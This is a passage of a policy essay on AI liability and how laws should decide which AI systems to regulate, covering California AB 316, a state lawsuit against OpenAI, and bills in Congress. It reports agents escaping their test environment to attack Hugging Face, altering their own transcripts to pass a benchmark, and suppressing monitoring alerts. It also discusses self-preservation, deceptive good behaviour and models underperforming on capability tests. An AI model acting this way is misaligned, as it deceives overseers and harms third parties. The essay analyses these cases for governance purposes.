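### Blaming the machine

The retailer might instead say that the desk acted on its own. *California AB 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It suits accidental agents well because it sets no minimum level of autonomy, and adding a scheduler would probably count as modifying or developing the system.

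The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had avoided liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The closest example came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

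AB 316 also leaves defendants free to dispute the cause of the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or blame another company. The injured person must still prove every part of the claim. Business groups had feared that the bill would stop them from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, and the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis records that senators clarified the point in September 2025.

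The retailer could therefore argue that nobody would have foreseen a lost confirmation leading to ten withdrawals. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about negligence and AI agents that injure people, argues that developers should not escape liability just because the route to the harm was new or obscure. This reasoning applies well to the desk, because the engineer wrote the scheduler to repeat failed cases, and taking money twice is an obvious risk of doing so.

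British regulators have taken a similar line on accountability. In March 2026, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the country's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI*. The paper made clear that autonomy does not dilute legal accountability, according to the law firm Ashurst. But it also accepted that autonomy, among other things, "may make it harder to establish responsibility", as quoted by another law firm, Wiggin.

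On 30 October the regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, in the DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), they told ministers what they expect of firms that sell such agents. The refund desk is not a personal agent because it works for the retailer.

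Guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the four regulators, is more relevant to accidental agency. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the authority's main concern is agents that start moving money, arranging loans or making investments. The authority noted that some products may need authorisation at launch and others may come within its rules as they evolve, so a firm cannot rely on what its product did on the first day.

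Legislators are still deciding whether to go further. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a dedicated AI liability law. In the US Congress, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer. This would reverse the usual role of intent, because a developer would be more clearly liable for an action it had not planned. A developer could escape the clause by proving that it had intended the harm, but other laws would then apply.

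### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing how far existing law reaches. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

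This argument requires neither proof that OpenAI wanted the attack nor a measurement of the agents' autonomy. The company's knowledge still matters, because Bonta also accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the reports it has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards.

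According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum.

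Bonta also wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, and these could matter more than the money. A judge who granted them would be deciding how a company must test its models, which is close to regulation.

### How autonomy returns

Although autonomy is no defence in California, it could help decide who pays for harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder, Smakman and colleagues, proposes five levels of autonomy for this purpose. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and its user is mostly liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move towards developers and integrators. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, so developers and providers bear more of the liability.

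The proposal follows British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, perhaps the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from criminal liability for how the car drives itself, because that person cannot control the car at the time and the company behind the technology had a chance to prevent the mistake.

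The comparison works less well for software that customers assemble. The retailer is both the developer and the user of its desk, so moving liability from one to the other changes nothing. If the language model's supplier counted as the developer instead, it would pay for harm caused by autonomy that the retailer's engineer had added. The retailer could then shift its losses to the supplier by removing its clerk, since that would raise the desk's level of autonomy.

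Liability should therefore fall on whoever controls how autonomously the system acts. A software firm that sold a refund agent with no way to require approval would be liable for payments that nobody could review, while a shop that turned approval off would be liable itself. Interface's reasoning supports this approach, because it uses autonomy to estimate how much control a user realistically has. But a court would need to know who had changed which settings and when, so it would need the same logs as a regulator.

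Autonomy also matters in an ordinary negligence case. Leaving out a payment limit is more careless if the system runs all night with nobody watching. A judge can take this into account without a precise scale of autonomy because the case involves only one system and one accident, whereas a licensing authority has to classify thousands of systems as above or below a threshold before anything has gone wrong.

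### Too many defendants, or none

The customer who lost £4,000 might struggle to prove who caused the loss. The model's supplier could say its model drafted a sensible plan from incomplete records, and the payment software's maker could say its software followed valid instructions. Both defences would be reasonable, because fixing any one part of the system might have prevented the repeated withdrawals.

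American courts have not settled how to divide responsibility when an AI agent causes harm. An Association for Computing Machinery brief, reported in Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, considers an agent that deleted a company's entire production database. The brief found no case law that determines whether the model provider, the company deploying the agent or the end user is responsible. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

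Suppose a court holds the retailer 60% responsible for the drained account, the payment software's maker 25% and the model's supplier 15%. If each pays only its share, the customer gets £2,400 from the retailer and has to pursue the other two companies for the remaining £1,600. Under the joint and several liability that Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, the customer could collect the full £4,000 from the retailer.

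Sometimes there may be no defendant to find. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, which notes that the law has long dealt with nonhuman persons, including corporations, rivers and Hindu idols. Each acts through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute or replace, but AI agents sometimes act without any identifiable human in such a role. Agent identifiers would help only if the people running the agents use them.

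Many victims also have no reason to sue. If the desk underpaid every refund by £3, the total could be large, but hardly anyone would go to court over £3. A regulator or a class action could combine the claims once somebody noticed the pattern.

### Damage that nobody can pay for

Liability also fails when the damage exceeds everything a company owns. A developer worth £1 billion might have a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected damage is £100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only £1 million a year. It would save money by skipping a £5 million-a-year safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage of 20 times its cost.

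Replacing negligence with strict liability would not fix this, because the company still could not pay, but compulsory insurance might. If the developer had to carry £10 billion of cover, the insurer's expected payout would be £10 million a year, so the insurer would have good reason to insist on the £5 million safeguard. However, the insurer would have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, and no insurer can promise to pay for unlimited damage.

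### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits against AI developers, but argues that relying on liability alone could be "in certain respects perverse". Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks and disclosing what they find. An internal memo warning that a model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, for example, could become the best evidence against the company that wrote it. This deterrent effect is especially worrying for advanced AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover its risks.

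In the California case, Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to do the research. But Bonta also faults OpenAI for withholding information. The complaint alleges that the company acknowledged the 80-odd incidents to investigators after disclosing only 27 publicly.

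Courts can reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by treating a failure to test as negligent. Ayres and Balkin include thorough testing among a designer's duties. This works when people know which tests to run, as they do for payment software, but a court can hardly blame a developer for omitting a test that nobody had invented. Strict liability would also reduce the incentive, because a company would have to pay whether or not it knew about the danger. Even then, its records could help a victim prove what caused the harm, so it would still have some reason not to keep them.

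Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

### What liability can replace

For a business like the retailer, liability could replace most rules based on intent. A statute could require anyone who runs an automated payment system to repay money it takes by mistake, whether the system is a fixed script or an agent. The retailer would then choose its own precautions. Legislators would still need to require a payment log so that the customer could prove the loss. They might also want to limit how much the system can take each day, so that the retailer could afford the repayments.

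Liability cannot replace advance checks on systems that could do more damage than their owners can pay for, or whose dangers only the developer can find. It also has little effect on an accident already under way. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

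## Is autonomy the right thing to regulate if the aim is to prevent catastrophe?

Liability does little to prevent damage that nobody could pay for, so a law meant to prevent catastrophe has to apply before any damage occurs. It needs a *trigger*, a fact about a system or its developer that makes the law's duties apply. Autonomy is one possible trigger.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a bill in the US Congress, gives a rough idea of the scale of a catastrophe. Its July 2026 text defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Many AI researchers also worry about a far worse outcome, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems.

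### The case for regulating agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- It can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- It affects the world without a person in between.
- It acts as if someone had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
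- Its decisions build on one another over a long period.

A search engine has little agency, because a researcher has to type each query and read the papers. A system that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review has much more.

Autonomy is closest to the second characteristic. Chan and colleagues give factory robots as an example of autonomy without agency, since many run unattended for long periods but affect only the product they make.

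Most of the harms they discuss build up slowly, through decisions that each look trivial but together do lasting damage. For example, a rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Similarly, a social media system that chooses posts to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to change what its users want. Nobody could approve every choice of post in advance, so autonomy is part of that problem.

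Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are more concerned with an irreversible loss of control. The route from autonomy to catastrophe in their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People let a very capable system act without approving each step.
2. The system pursues something they did not intend.
3. It gains access or resources that nobody gave it.
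4. It prevents people from correcting it or switching it off.
5. It becomes powerful enough to win a conflict with people, and harms them on an enormous scale.

Step 1 is already routine among users of coding agents. Step 2 can happen when developers specify a goal badly and the system satisfies its wording but defeats its purpose. It can also happen when a system learns a goal that produces good behaviour in training but different behaviour in use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are an example of the first problem, because they pursued a passing score that was only meant to measure their skill. The attack is also good evidence for step 3, since the agents were supposed to be working in isolation.

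The evidence for step 4 is patchier. Bengio and colleagues argue that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, so an agent may try to preserve itself even if nobody asked it to. They cite experiments in which models deceived people or faked agreement with their developers' aims. The OpenAI agents altered their own transcripts, but apparently to pass the benchmark rather than to survive.

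Nothing like step 5 has happened, and the argument that it could is based on the balance of power. Two countries that can destroy each other have a reason to keep the peace, but that reason disappears if one of them finds a way to win. An AI system that could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and no longer needed human labour, might be able to win against humans, and so lack that reason. Bengio and colleagues also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. These surveys show that the worry is common among experts, but not how step 5 would occur.

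A system also has to be very capable to get through steps 3 to 5, which involve breaking into computers, deceiving skilled people and planning far ahead. Bengio and colleagues accept this, arguing that both the probability and the severity of a loss of control rise with capability. Several of the precautions they suggest don't involve human approval, such as limiting what a system knows, what actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan. Their argument is a good reason to regulate agency in very capable systems, but it gives little support to regulating autonomy everywhere.

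### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem by building powerful AI that has no goals of its own. One part of their proposed "Scientist AI" generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will damage a patient's liver, and two theories fit the evidence. The first has a probability of 0.8 and implies a 5% chance of damage. The second has a probability of 0.2 and implies a 50% chance. The system would answer 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would answer 5% and be overconfident.

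Scientist AI could also check each action an agent proposes, estimate the probability of harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. This would work like a human checkpoint, except that the system would not get tired after 50 requests.

Rules about autonomy would still be needed under the proposal. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on the answer and feeding back the result. The retailer's engineer built a loop like this with a short scheduling program. They mention building a dangerous new weapon as one such goal, which a person could pursue without automating anything.

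### When a person approves everything

Suppose an AI assistant knows as much biology as an expert but can only answer questions. A man with some laboratory training wants to start an epidemic but keeps failing at a difficult stage. He describes each failure, the assistant explains what went wrong, and he eventually succeeds. A rule based on autonomy would not have applied, because a person chose and carried out every action. Requiring human approval would not have helped either, because he would have approved every request.

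People can also lose control gradually while still approving every decision. Suppose a government uses AI to draft its budgets, and ministers read and approve each one. The drafts are good, so the finance ministry stops hiring economists. After 15 years, nobody there can write a budget or find a serious mistake in one. If the same has happened in the courts, the banks and the army, ministers can still reject the AI's drafts, but they have no alternative to them. This puts at risk what Chan and colleagues call *collective self-governance*, the capacity and ongoing practice of deciding together how to run a community.

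An inspector who checked the budget records would find a genuine human approval on every page. Laws against catastrophe would probably miss this too. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a "single incident", and so do the state laws on advanced AI. An earlier federal draft left that condition out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it still counted only deaths, injuries and property damage, and a country could lose the ability to govern itself without any of these.

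The opposite mistake, regulating systems that are autonomous but harmless, can also contribute to a disaster by using up inspectors' time. Suppose a country has 50,000 highly autonomous systems, of which 5 could cause a catastrophe. Most of the others are warehouse robots and agents that send meeting reminders, which scored high for autonomy and low for risk in Anthropic's data. If an authority inspects 5,000 of the 50,000 at random each year, each dangerous system has a 90% chance of going uninspected that year. If a quick test of capability could safely exclude 49,000, the authority could inspect the remaining 1,000 in about ten weeks.

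### Other possible triggers

The table compares autonomy with five alternatives. The entries are judgements.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How early it can apply | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Unsupervised systems, including accidental agents | Misuse, and gradual loss of control with human approval | Once someone has assembled the system | Have a person approve everything unread |
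| Capability | Models that could help with weapons, hacking or deception | Simple software with too much access | Once there is a partly trained model to test | Make the model underperform on the test |
| Training computation | Models from the largest training runs | Capable models that took less computation | Before training | Use better algorithms |
| Stakes of the setting | Systems that control power grids, markets or other critical services | General models that nobody has connected to anything yet | When someone decides to use the system there | Describe the use as something else |
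| Developer's size | The biggest AI companies, including systems they use internally | Small developers, and people who run open-weight models | Before training | Split the company |
| Developer's conduct | Careless testing, weak security and ignored warnings | Dangers that a careful developer could not foresee | During development, if inspectors have access | Produce good paperwork |

Capability is closest to what people fear, but a regulator has to be able to measure it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). To enforce it, someone would have to determine that a system had reached that level, or preferably that it was about to. Compulsory testing also depends on the government's ability to evaluate models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance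 of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which the government must evaluate a model before release, but the developer can go ahead if the evaluator misses the deadline. If the evaluator is understaffed, models could be released before their evaluations are finished.

Training computation is a very useful basis for a threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. But the threshold is hard to keep up to date as algorithms improve. Under a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Capable models could become much cheaper to train while Congress debated the change.

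Lowering the threshold brings in more companies. When a draft bill by Anthropic set it at 10^25 operations, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That is a good objection if the start-ups' models are harmless, but if better algorithms let a start-up train a model as dangerous as today's best, the law ought to cover it.

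A threshold based on a developer's spending spares start-ups more reliably. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin gives this as a reason for the FRONTIER Act's tiers. Inspectors can also check a company's accounts more easily than its model's abilities. But such a law does little to constrain a small firm that achieves something dangerous cheaply.

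Conduct is the most flexible trigger for regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI companies, combined with a power to block unsafe models. Such a duty can cover dangers nobody foresaw when the law passed. But a company may not learn what the duty requires until a court has ruled on somebody else's accident, which is too late if the accident was a catastrophe.

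### Four systems under each trigger

Four systems serve as examples. A large AI company sells the biology assistant. A medium-sized broker runs an automated trader that follows fixed rules. Another large AI company uses a powerful research agent, which it never releases, to design and run experiments for building the next model. The retailer still runs its refund desk.

| Trigger | Biology assistant | Automated trader | Research agent | Refund desk |
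|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability | Yes | No | Yes | No, if the inspector assesses the whole desk |
| Training computation above 10^26 | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Perhaps for its model, not for the desk |
| Stakes of the setting | No, because anyone can use it at home | Yes | Yes, if the law lists AI research | No |
| Developer's size | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Conduct is not in the table because the result would depend on how careful each developer had been.

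A law meant to prevent catastrophe should cover the biology assistant and the research agent, and leave the refund desk to ordinary consumer law. A test based on capability classifies all three correctly, but one based on autonomy misses the biology assistant and wrongly covers the refund desk.

The trader is a harder case. Knight Capital's router had almost no capability, yet it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because it could send orders straight to the market. That is less than half of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold, but a fault in software shared by several brokers might cause losses above it. Regulators can identify this danger from the stakes of the setting, but not from the system's capability. Financial regulators already limit orders to prevent such losses, so a law on advanced AI could leave the problem to them.

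The research agent is the strongest case for including autonomy. Suppose two companies of the same size do AI research in the same setting, with equally capable models and the same amount of computation. At one, scientists read the plan for each experiment before it runs. At the other, thousands of copies of the model run for a week before anyone checks what they have done. Only a rule that considers autonomy would distinguish the two companies.

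A duty that begins only on release would never apply to this agent, because the company keeps it for internal use.

### What lawmakers and laboratories chose in 2026

Accidents with autonomous agents were a large part of the case for new American laws in 2026. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". A letter to the Senate from advocacy groups cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (ARI, 2026). Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But the bills mostly use criteria other than autonomy to decide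 whom they cover.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act regulates developers based on computation and size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill covers a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties increase if it has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They increase again at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending. The bill counts affiliates, so a company could not avoid the thresholds by splitting into subsidiaries.

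Autonomy enters through the definition of catastrophic risk, which lists three ways a model could contribute to an incident:

- It helps someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts "without meaningful human oversight" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

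The first part of this definition covers the biology assistant and the other two could cover the research agent, so the definition handles both misuse and autonomy. Developers would also have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm, because the bill lists the two separately. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the government could suspend the company's internal use of it as well as its release.

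The first threshold is the weak point because it excludes any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations from the bill's definition of a frontier model, however capable the model is. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold. The July version of the bill let a new official at the Commerce Department raise the thresholds, but they should be lowered if capable models need less computation every year.

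Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That trigger suits the biology assistant better than the research agent.

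The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use, so it would cover the research agent. It would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would limit autonomy, but only for very capable systems doing one especially consequential kind of work. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

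Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would therefore depend on both a jump in capability and how the model is used. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

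Anthropic's leaked draft bill in October had used predicted harm as the trigger instead. The government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This trigger is based on the right outcome, but a regulator would have to show that a model threatened that much harm before any had occurred. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it harder to stop a dangerous release.

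AI companies had already moved away from general autonomy in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a risk category. The April 2025 version tracked AI self-improvement instead and made long-range autonomy a subject for further research. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly set a threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. These thresholds measure capability, meaning what a model could do unaided, so a model can cross them even if its developer approves every action.

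### Autonomy as a multiplier

Most of these proposals fit a combined view, in which autonomy matters because it multiplies the harm that capability and access make possible. The experiments on approval requests give some idea of the multiplier's size. Reviewers stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad requests. Removing a reviewer who stops 14% multiplies the harm that gets through by 1/0.86, or about 1.2, and removing one who stops 76% multiplies it by 1/0.24, or about 4.

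That effect is small compared with the effect of access, since the same mistake could cost £15 at a refund desk and billions on a power grid. But human reviewers also slow a system down. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can approve at most 960 in an eight-hour day. An unattended system that takes a million actions a day would make about 1,000 times as many mistakes at the same error rate. Most of the damage from autonomy therefore seems to come from speed and volume. Limiting the number of actions a system can take could remove much of that danger without bringing back the reviewer.

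Risk can't literally be capability times access times autonomy. By that formula, the biology assistant would pose no risk because it has no autonomy, but it is still dangerous because the man in the laboratory can act on its help. Knight's router is also hard to reconcile with the combined view, because it ruined the company with almost no capability. Access is the only one of the three factors that both disasters require, provided it includes what the user can reach.

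A law could allow for this by choosing which systems to cover based on their capability or access, then imposing stricter duties on the more autonomous ones. The biology assistant would need safeguards against misuse, the research agent would need those plus supervision and limits on how long it runs, and the reminder agent would need none of these.

Researchers could test whether autonomy multiplies the other factors. They could run a weaker and a stronger model on the same tasks in a simulated company, with narrow or broad access, and with or without a human reviewer. Suppose removing the reviewer raises serious violations from 1 to 3 per 1,000 tasks for the weaker model with narrow access. Suppose also that the stronger model with broad access commits 20 per 1,000 with a reviewer. If autonomy is a multiplier, the stronger model should commit about 60 without one. If it commits 22, autonomy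 adds a fixed amount and matters much less for the most dangerous systems.

Reports of near misses would also be useful if they recorded how capable each system was, what it could access and who was supervising it. The combined view would look wrong if the worst incidents mostly involved people misusing chat assistants, or if supervised agents did as much damage as equally capable unsupervised ones. The July 2026 attack fits the view, since capable agents working unsupervised got access they were not meant to have, but there was no supervised group to compare them with.

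A record of good behavior may be misleading for the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with dangerous goals would have reason to behave well until it could expect to succeed. Developers could try to expose such goals by making a model believe that a new version is about to replace it. Bengio and colleagues would do this only with extreme care and in an isolated environment. OpenAI thought it had such an environment in July.
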